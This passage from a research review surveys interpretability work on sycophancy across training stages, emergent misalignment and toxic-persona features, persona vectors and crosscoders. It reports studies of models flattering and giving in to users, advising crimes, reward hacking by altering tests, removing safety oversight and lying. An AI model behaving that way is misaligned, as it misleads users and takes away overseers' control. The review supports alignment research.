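| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

ELEPHANT is the only test on which supervised fine-tuning is clearly the main source of the rise. On SycEval, it lowered the score relative to the base model in all three families. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion questions came in the final reinforcement learning, after preference training had finished. The ELEPHANT result also has a weak baseline, because the base models' replies were often incoherent and the researchers could use only 15–48% of them.

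Some large changes are also not visible in the ELEPHANT averages. On Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be at fault, DPO made OLMo 3 validate the poster more often (up 13.6 points), avoid direct guidance more often (up 18.1), and accept the poster's framing less often (down 17.2). The average in the table excludes the last two measures. DPO seems to have made the model more soothing and evasive but less willing to accept the user's account, so it is hard to describe the overall change as more or less sycophantic.

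### Influence and firmness

A model can also resist a suggestion simply because it was very sure of its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two. They read the probabilities a model assigns to the lettered options and define

gap = log(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

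Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to its own answer and 10% to answer B, a gap of about 2.1 in log probability. The user adds "I think the answer is B", the probabilities become 60% and 30%, and the gap falls to about 0.7. The suggestion shifted the gap by 1.4, but the model keeps its answer. The same shift would have flipped a model that began at 50% and 30%, where the gap is only 0.5. Counting flips would make the first model look more resistant, although the suggestion moved both equally.

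Yao and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints from five lineages, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Post-training multiplied the margin between a model's top answer and its second-best by two to twenty, but hardly changed whose suggestions had more influence. Base models already shifted more toward a professor's suggestion than toward one from a stranger who is usually wrong, and in 196 of 200 such comparisons the released model ranked the suggestions as its base model did. Some of this apparent deference is only priming, because listing an option without anyone endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation.

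The results were different in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave in more often than its base, even when comparing answers held equally firmly. When the user's reply named an alternative, the post-trained models adopted it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 changed even its firmest answers.

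This explains much of the disagreement over OLMo 3. SycEval's prompts always name a wrong answer, and when Blank and colleagues did the same, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, which left DPO almost no room to raise the rate. DPO's effect appears when the user objects without offering an alternative, a case Yang and colleagues did not test. SycEval also pools suggestions made before the question with objections made after the answer, and Yao and colleagues found that the two have different origins.

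All three groups found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to an objection. Its developers drew the preference pairs from a large pool of models, using a language model as judge. The effect of DPO depends on how these pairs are made. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the replies, the rate of giving in after DPO was 27.0% instead of 7.0%.

Firmness may also explain why SycEval scores drop from the base checkpoint to the supervised one, though Yang and colleagues did not measure it. It poorly explains the rise Blank and colleagues saw, because OLMo 2 became firmer at every stage, and if OLMo 3 did too, it gave in more often despite being more confident in its answers. It is also unclear why OLMo 3's opinion score jumped during the final reinforcement learning, since how often it abandoned correct answers barely changed at that stage.

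### Inside preference-tuned models

Blank and colleagues also compared the OLMo 3 checkpoints internally. On their test questions, they averaged each model's activations over its own reply and subtracted the supervised model's average from the DPO model's. The result was a direction representing what DPO had changed, and its causal effect was strongest at layer 20. They then searched the training data for pairs whose chosen and rejected replies differed along that direction. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy, even though the same method had earlier reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% after removing 30,000 examples. Comparing checkpoints can therefore locate a behaviour inside a model without identifying the data that taught it.

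Yang and colleagues built a sycophancy direction from a single checkpoint of each model. For each of 450 opinion questions, they subtracted the activation at the answer that disagrees with the user from the activation at the answer that agrees, then averaged the differences. Adding this direction roughly doubled judged sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but did almost nothing in OLMo 3. They then used the direction to score training data. In each model family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

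This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. The highest-scoring texts are full of words like "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. Chosen replies also scored higher than rejected ones on this direction in OLMo 3, where Blank and colleagues' judge found no preference for agreement. A large number of examples also need not mean a large effect, since about 75,000 of the Qwen pairs were enough to produce OLMo 3's whole rise.

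Preference training may well change mostly a model's tone and presentation. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze Gemma 2 and used a standard preference dataset to train a small adapter that could only turn SAE features up or down at one layer. They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO. They sorted the features into those for style, such as punctuation and lists, and those for ethics, safety and honesty. In the 2-billion-parameter model, disabling the adapter's changes to style features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while disabling its changes to the ethics, safety and honesty features raised it only to 2.63.

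The adapter exaggerates what ordinary preference training does. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it cut the win rate on a test of open-ended replies from 35% to 0.2%, whereas full training with SimPO generally leaves models coherent. Still, anyone who compares checkpoints from before and after a preference stage will probably have to sort through many formatting changes before finding anything about honesty.

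The training method also matters. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify from the activations which of two replies was labeled as preferred in the dataset. KTO made the preferred reply easiest to identify, and GRPO also made it easier. PPO, the classic reinforcement learning method for RLHF, and SimPO changed little. DPO and ORPO, which both learn from pairs of replies, made it harder in the Llama and Qwen models. A crosscoder comparison suggested that DPO had rotated shared features while ORPO had weakened them, but ORPO also badly damaged the Llama model's general performance.

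The KTO result is mildly encouraging for studying models trained on thumbs-up data, but it shows only that the dataset's preferred reply became easier to read, and a manipulative reply that users like would count as preferred too. Sinha and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or test whether changing the features changes behaviour, and their starting models had already been through instruction training. A matched control needs the same training method as well as the same prompts, or the comparison will pick up differences between algorithms.

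In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to find the neurons responsible for sycophancy. They trained a probe on SAE features to recognize sycophantic replies, traced its weights back to about 3% of Gemma 2's MLP neurons, and retrained only those neurons on non-sycophantic replies. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 91% to 50% on opinion questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on those about philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions.

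A real set of "sycophancy neurons" should not behave like that. Choosing neurons with a probe on raw activations gave broadly similar results, and no baseline used a random 3% of neurons, so it is unclear how much the choice mattered. O'Brien and colleagues applied the method to two sizes of Gemma 2 but did not compare either with an earlier checkpoint, and the neurons that best predict sycophancy may not be the ones that training changed.

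### Choosing checkpoints, and what agreement leaves out

The right pair of checkpoints to compare depends on the kind of agreement being studied. Researchers first have to measure the behaviour at each training stage, then compare the models from before and after the stage where it jumps. In OLMo 3, the supervised and DPO checkpoints are the right pair for studying how a model gives in when a user objects without giving a reason. For soothing advice, the right pair is mainly the base and supervised checkpoints, and for echoed opinions, the DPO and final ones.

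Blank and colleagues' retrained Tülu 3 and the official DPO model may make a better comparison than any official pair. Both start from the same checkpoint and use the same training method and prompts, yet one gives in 27.0% of the time and the other 7.0%. This comparison is close to a matched control, although the two sets of training replies also differ in quality and style.

Even comparing this pair would isolate general agreement, not targeted manipulation. For a behaviour to count as learned manipulation, the ratings must have rewarded it, and OLMo 3's preference data did not reward agreement. The benchmarks also average over users, and standard sycophancy tests failed to detect the model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% gameable users.

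An average could mislead because Shapira and colleagues' condition applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt can reveal who the user is. Suppose 2% of users reward agreement strongly enough to raise it from 20% to 94% in their conversations. The other 98% mildly prefer correction, and agreement with them falls from 20% to 18%. The overall rate drops to 19.5%, so a stage-by-stage chart would show the model becoming slightly less sycophantic after preference training.

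Some of the ability to treat people differently may come from pretraining, since base models already give more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But that comparison varies the credibility of a claim's source, and none of the three groups varied how vulnerable the user was. To test for targeting of vulnerable users, researchers could give the checkpoint from each training stage the same request from a dependent user and an independent one, and look for the stage at which the replies begin to differ.

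## Feature comparisons that found the personas behind emergent misalignment

The most complete search so far for what training changed inside a model concerns emergent misalignment, a much cruder behaviour than flattery. It occurs when a model trained on examples that are bad in one narrow way becomes harmful in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect mostly disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

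*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the result to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

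A model can become misaligned without being given bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. As in Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model received only a score for what it wrote. It became broadly misaligned in several of the four subjects tested, and a version without safety training became more misaligned. Some of these models began to mention characters other than ChatGPT in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

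### From 2.1 million features to ten

Insecure code and a bank robbery have little in common on the surface. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model represented them in a related way, and that comparing its activations before and after training would reveal how. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it read pretraining text. They then kept the SAE fixed and applied it to the chat model, before and after each harmful fine-tuning, in four steps:

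1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and average each feature's strength over all the tokens and prompts.
2. Subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and rank the features by how much they rose.
3. Steer with each of the top features. Adding a feature's direction to the original model should cause misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model should reduce it.
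4. Interpret the features that have this effect, mainly by reading the texts that activate them most.

The researchers averaged the increases over nine misaligned models and took the 1,000 features with the largest averages as candidates. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. Because steering too strongly can make a model incoherent, they then tried each of these at 15 strengths and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They selected the ten features that caused the most misalignment under this limit. Subtracting these features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

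The steering step was essential because a researcher who relied on the ranking alone would have started with the wrong features. Wang and colleagues number the features by rank, and the most powerful one is number 10. The other nine on the final list rank between 31st and 573rd, so none of the nine features that rose most is on the list.

### The toxic persona and the sarcasm features

In pretraining text, feature 10 responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. The feature's peak strength is higher on one of these persona jailbreaks than on an ordinary request 96% of the time. When the researchers added the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a cartoonish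 villain. It asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives when offered a single wish. Wang and colleagues call this the "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

Many of the other features on the list involve sarcasm. One responds to long passages of sarcastically bad advice, another to sarcasm in reported speech, and a third to sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Their directions are correlated but not identical.

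The features also have different effects. Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while adding one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to show more activity in sarcasm features, and those trained on subtly wrong advice more in an understatement feature. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features produce particular behaviours.

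They did find a plausible reason why training on bad advice about cars would strengthen the toxic persona. They steered the original model towards that persona and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Making the persona more active thus directly lowers the model's training loss on wrong advice, and it also brings out the persona's other behaviors.

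### Warning signs in models that pass the behavioural test

Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. They had used nine of these models to rank the features, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new models would be. The cases where the feature rose but the behavioural score did not are more interesting.

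One experiment used datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect ones in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of either dataset was bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. A developer monitoring the feature could have noticed the problem well before it appeared in the models' answers.

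Another case involved reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how it is scored. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheat, for example by altering the tests that were supposed to check them. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a control trained on honest answers. It was less active than in the broadly misaligned models. On other tests, the cheating model was more likely to:

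- answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have
- remove safety oversight that got in the way of its task
- invent facts about events after its training data ended.

A reasoning model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also scored 0% on the main test, and it too became more deceptive and more likely to remove oversight. Wang and colleagues report the rise in the toxic persona feature only for the fine-tuned GPT-4o.

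They repeated the four-step comparison on that model, using the three new tests as prompts, and found a feature that responds to one character lying to another. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o increased false answers on the missing-tool questions, while adding the toxic persona did not. A model that has learned to manipulate users may well resemble the lying character more than the toxic persona. If so, an auditor who monitored only the toxic persona could miss the manipulation.

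Low activation of the toxic persona feature doesn't rule out misalignment, either. After fine-tuning on human-written data, some models gave misaligned answers while the feature stayed nearly inactive. These answers came with general incoherence, and the researchers think they have a different cause. Conversely, when they retrained the insecure-code model on correct health advice, misalignment fell to 0.5%, but the feature's activation did not return to its original level.

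### Why this was an easy case

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several conditions made their search easier. They already knew what behaviour they were looking for, and their prompts and grader model let them elicit and recognize it easily, without extensive sampling. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow and had a strong effect, so they could reasonably expect the misaligned features to be among those that changed most. After longer training, a model's representations may shift too far for an ordinary SAE, and the researchers suggest that crosscoders might then work better.

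A search for manipulation aimed at a few users would have almost none of these advantages. Averaging over prompts is a particular problem. Suppose a feature rises by 1 in conversations with gameable users and in no others. If gameable users write 2% of the prompts, the feature's average increase is 0.02, and it will rank below every feature that rises by 0.05 in all conversations. If they write half the prompts, the average is 0.5 and the feature is much easier to find. Only four of the 44 misalignment prompts involve a vulnerable user.

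A variant of the procedure depends less on knowing the behaviour in advance. The researchers ran the models on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the misalignment prompts, then ranked the features again. The toxic persona ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd. Two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000, but an auditor who read the first hundred would have found the most important ones. The steering step, however, still needs a test that recognizes the behaviour, and Wang and colleagues don't know how it would perform without one.

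For a model trained on ratings, this variant would rank features on the rated conversations. These would include conversations with gameable users, even if nobody knew which users those were. But those conversations would make up only a small share of the average, and planted backdoors pose the same difficulty.

### Subtracting a matched control

Wang and colleagues ranked features against the original GPT-4o, not against a matched control. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained a control for each of their misaligned models. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on medical, legal or security questions, once with good answers and once with subtly harmful ones. For each feature they then computed

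shift = average strength in the misaligned model − average strength in the control

using the same 44 prompts as Wang and colleagues. On the eight standard questions, 17–35% of the misaligned models' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

Even with the control subtracted, most of the 200 features that rose most had no obvious connection to misalignment. Many tracked conversation structure or responded to particular tokens. The relevant ones included features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, role-play and manipulation strategies. The features that fell included those for refusal, empathetic language, crisis response and the model's identity as an assistant.

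Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the features and selected 126 to steer with, about 30 per model. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when added to the aligned models. The strongest was a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B. Steering with it made the model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. As with GPT-4o, the size of a feature's rise did not predict the effect of steering with it.

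To check whether steering with any feature that had risen could cause misalignment, the researchers picked 50 features at random from the same top 200 in each of three models. At the best steering strength that kept answers coherent, these features produced misaligned answers 0.06–0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected features. Reading the descriptions clearly helped because the researchers knew what sort of character they were looking for. But manipulation that users reward might look like warmth or encouragement, and someone searching for villains could easily miss it.

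Features that weaken during training also deserve attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on harmful medical advice weakened a feature that is active when the model describes its role as an assistant. Strengthening it again cut misaligned answers from 23% to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues' ranking would have missed this feature because it includes only features that increase.

### Persona vectors and the sycophancy direction

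Researchers who already know which trait they care about can find a direction for it without an SAE. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues prompted a model to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and also to show its opposite. They used a judge model to keep only the replies that clearly did so. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of replies. According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector correlated strongly with how much the model then showed the trait. Chen and colleagues also proposed measuring training data against the vectors, so that developers could flag a suspicious dataset before training on it.

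This tool is attractive for studying feedback training because a developer could extract the sycophancy vector once and then measure every checkpoint against it. Later work gives several reasons to interpret the results cautiously.

Chen and colleagues showed that steering with a persona vector can control sycophancy, but other directions can too. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports on vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were built without any examples of sycophancy. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a direction built to target it in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although they pointed in quite different directions from the targeted one. If several directions can reduce sycophancy, steering successfully with one is poor evidence that training changed that direction.

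A sycophancy vector may also capture only some kinds of sycophancy. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from OLMo 3 and found that preference training (DPO) made the model harder to steer towards sycophancy. Yet in Blank and colleagues' tests, the same stage made OLMo 3 abandon correct answers far more often. The two results are compatible if playing an agreeable character and giving in to "Are you sure?" depend on different things inside the model. But they mean a checkpoint could look less sycophantic when measured with the vector, even as it abandons correct answers more often.

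Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether persona vectors could screen training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on two versions of the data for each of 12 false facts. One version came from instructions to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two scored about equally on all eight persona vectors. Both scored higher than true controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness.

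The vectors detected that the data were false but did not indicate how much harm would follow. How strongly the model still represented the true fact after training was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment when the data came from instructions to assert the falsehood. Similarly, the toxic persona's rise at 5% bad data may indicate that some of the training answers were wrong without indicating much about how badly the model will eventually behave.

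### Did training create the persona or amplify it?

Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o learned the toxic persona in pretraining and that fine-tuning made it more active. Their SAE alone can't establish this because they trained it only on the base model, so it has no features for anything fine-tuning might have created. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their comparison.

The steering results are better evidence, because adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o made it act like a villain even though it had not been trained on any of the bad advice. It must already have been able to act like one. The reinforcement learning results also fit this explanation, since a score carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues take them to mean that training probably drew on a representation the model already had.

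*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the idea more directly by finding the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects and kept the few directions that accounted for most of the difference in each. The sets of directions from different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008.

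Nadaf then intervened on the shared directions in several ways:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions from activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% when removing random directions |
| Add the directions to the model without harmful fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | no misalignment from a random direction of the same size |
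| Stop certain weights from being updated along the directions | 26.6% | 26.7% without the restriction |

Removing the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating text, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. The model seems to need these directions to become misaligned, but once it is, other mechanisms may also produce the behaviour.

These are the strongest results in favour of an existing persona, though they come from a single model. The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so Nadaf can't rule out that he had taken away its ability to represent any bad character. He extracted the directions from a model that had already been through instruction training, so they might have come from that stage instead of pretraining.

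Moskvoretskii and colleagues help answer the last question. They extracted persona vectors from OLMo 3 checkpoints throughout pretraining, using stories about a character named Alex because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. Usable directions for evil and sycophancy existed after 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors were only loosely aligned with the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical), but they could still steer the finished chat model. The researchers found much the same in Apertus, another open model, starting from its first available checkpoint. They did not study emergent misalignment, so their results don't show whether harmful fine-tuning uses these directions.

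Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings on the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Insecure-code training also made the models less consistent when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role, but training on secure code caused most of that loss too.

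Costa and Vicente also looked for the damage in the activations of Qwen3-235B. They gave it 1,000 persona descriptions and measured how many directions the resulting activations varied along, using the participation ratio

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Four equal variances give a PR of 4, while variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give only about 1.9. Simply moving every persona towards a villain by the same amount would leave the PR unchanged. At the final layer it was 10.5% lower after insecure-code training, a drop about seven percentage points larger than with secure code. Averaged over all layers, however, the difference between the two was only half a point, and each kind of training had a single run. This is thin evidence for collapse inside the model.

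The questionnaire results are a more serious objection to the idea that the model has simply become a villain. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low, but most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated both highly. According to Costa and Vicente, collapse and a shift towards a darker persona can happen together. A list of features that became more active wouldn't show collapse, so to detect it researchers would have to compare how both models represent many different characters.

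Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object that a general persona should appear on every prompt, while emergent misalignment depends on the prompt. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's activations on each test prompt were from its average activation on the training prompts. After training, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told the original models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance.

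They also found that a direction from one misaligned model may not work in another. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing a direction from an insecure-code version of the same model raised them to 15.3%. This is hard to reconcile with a single direction causing all emergent misalignment. It conflicts less with the toxic persona feature, which rose in GPT-4o after both kinds of training, because Li and colleagues' directions come from differences in average activations. These may mix a shared persona with details of the training data, such as the format of code.

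Emergent misalignment seems to come largely from existing personas becoming more active. The same is plausible for sycophancy, because its direction forms early, but nobody has tested this in a model trained on user ratings. Li and colleagues' results suggest that training on ratings might mainly change which conversations activate the sycophantic persona.

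## Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models

An SAE trained only on the base model, like the one Wang and colleagues used, can miss features that later training creates, because it rebuilds every activation from directions already in its dictionary. Suppose the dictionary holds just (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), because the base model never used the third entry. After fine-tuning, an activation changes from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 2). The SAE still assigns a strength of 3 to the first feature and 0 to the second, so a researcher comparing feature strengths would see no change. The 2 in the third entry becomes part of the reconstruction error.

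A second SAE, trained on the fine-tuned model, could learn a direction for the new part, but its features would not match the first SAE's one to one. Features are numbered differently in each training run, and one SAE may use several features for a concept that the other represents with one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* by training a single dictionary on both models at once.

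### One strength, two directions

Both models read the same text, and for each token the crosscoder takes in both activations, h_base and h_chat. It computes one strength for each feature:

f = ReLU(e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b)

The vectors e_base and e_chat and the number b are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each feature also has two directions, one per model, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the two activations:

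rebuilt h_base = Σ f × d_base + constant

rebuilt h_chat = Σ f × d_chat + constant

The sums run over all the features, and each model has its own constant. Training minimizes

‖h_base − rebuilt h_base‖² + ‖h_chat − rebuilt h_chat‖² + μ Σ f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction and μ sets how strongly the penalty favours a sparse description.

Because the strength is the same for both models, a crosscoder must represent any difference between them in the directions. In the earlier flattery example, training changed an activation from (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6), and an ordinary SAE recorded a rise in strength from 5 to 7. A crosscoder could record the same change as a strength of 5 with a base direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a chat direction of (0.84, 1.12), which is 1.4 times as long as the base direction.

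The penalty adds the norms of a feature's two directions. If the chat direction has a norm of 1, including a base direction of norm 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, the norm would rise only from 1 to √1.01, or by about 0.005. Adding the norms makes the penalty for a small base direction about twenty times as large, so training tends to remove that direction. Lindsey and colleagues wanted this effect because it produces features that belong clearly to one model.

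Researchers compared the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model using a crosscoder with a million features. Most features were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. Most of these exclusive features had no obvious meaning, and the researchers described their interpretable examples as cherry-picked.

### Measuring which model a feature belongs to

To sort features into these groups, Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference:

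Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A feature with no base direction scores 1, a feature with no chat direction scores 0, and a feature with equal norms scores 0.5. A feature with a norm of 0.05 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model scores Δ = ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975. Scores from 0.9 to 1 count as chat-only, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and 0 to 0.1 as base-only.

A feature counts as chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and as shared if the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one. Many changes fall in between. The flattery feature, 40% stronger after training, scores about 0.64 and belongs to none of the three groups, so anyone who reads only the chat-only list will miss it.

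### Why many "new" features are not new

The score is only as good as the norms, and Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the penalty distorts them.

They call one of these errors complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, and μ is 0.6. Reconstructing a contribution of true size a with one of size c adds (a − c)² + 0.6c to the training loss, which is lowest at c = a − 0.3. The chat contribution therefore shrinks to 0.7 and the base contribution disappears. The trained crosscoder gives a score of 1, where the true ratio would have given 0.85, and the concept's contribution to the base model becomes part of that model's reconstruction error.

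The other error, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared feature of strength α, whose directions both have norm 1, for a penalty of α × (1 + 1) = 2α. It can also use a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together, which reconstruct the activations equally well for a penalty of α + α = 2α. The loss is the same either way. If the crosscoder learns the pair, a concept that both models share looks like two separate concepts, one gained in training and one lost.

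To expose these errors, Minder and colleagues test whether a supposedly chat-only feature helps to explain the base model's activations. They call the test latent scaling. For each feature, they find the number β that makes β × f × d_chat fit the base activations best over many tokens, find the same number for the chat activations, and take the ratio:

ν = β_base / β_chat

If a concept always has the same size when present, β is that size multiplied by how often the concept is present when the feature fires. Suppose the size is 2 in both models, and the concept is present every time in the chat model but only 30% of the time in the base model. Then β is 2 for chat and 0.6 for base, and ν is 0.3. A feature that exists only in the chat model should have a ν near 0, and one present equally in both should have a ν near 1. Fitting the feature to the base model's reconstruction error instead of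 its activations detects shrinkage, and fitting it to the reconstruction detects decoupling.

The remedy was to change how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on feature strengths or norms. Instead, for each batch of tokens, it keeps the largest feature strengths, scaled by the norms, up to an average of k per token, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, there is no pressure to shrink small base directions. The limit also discourages decoupling, because a chat-only and base-only pair uses two of the k places where a shared feature would use one.

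Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on several pairs of models. Here a feature counts as false if its ν is above 0.6:

| Models compared | Exclusive to the later model, with the penalty | False | Exclusive to the later model, with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
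| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the closest to a comparison of checkpoints from before and after feedback training. Both Qwen models were already reasoning models, and one had also undergone extended reinforcement learning. Even so, the better crosscoder found no features exclusive to the later model. Finding no such features after a round of feedback training would therefore be unsurprising, and would be weak evidence that the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

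### What chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B

The main experiment compared layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, using crosscoders with 73,728 features each, about 100 of them active per token. To test whether the features mattered for behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the chat directions of a chosen set of features at their current strengths, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's. If the chosen features account for what chat training changed, adding them should bring the hybrid's predictions close to the chat model's.

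When the chat model's whole reconstruction replaced the base model's, the KL divergence fell by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The two kinds of crosscoder did equally well. They capture the same information and differ in which features they label as chat-only.

To compare those labels fairly, the researchers took the 3,176 chat-only features from the crosscoder with the penalty and the 3,176 highest-scoring features from the BatchTopK one. They ranked each set by relative norm difference and split it in half. With BatchTopK, adding the top half cut the KL over the first nine tokens by 50%, and adding the bottom half cut it by 6%. With the penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the penalty crosscoder's features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's, so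 that crosscoder had learned useful features that ranking by norm difference did not identify.

The reconstruction error also accounts for much of the difference between the two models. When the researchers swapped in only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild, the KL over full responses fell slightly more than it did with the features. Over the first nine tokens, it fell much less than with the features. The crosscoder seems good at capturing how a reply begins, such as whether it opens with a refusal, and weaker on what comes later. This is a problem for studying manipulation, which may depend on something later in the reply, such as a warning left out of the third paragraph.

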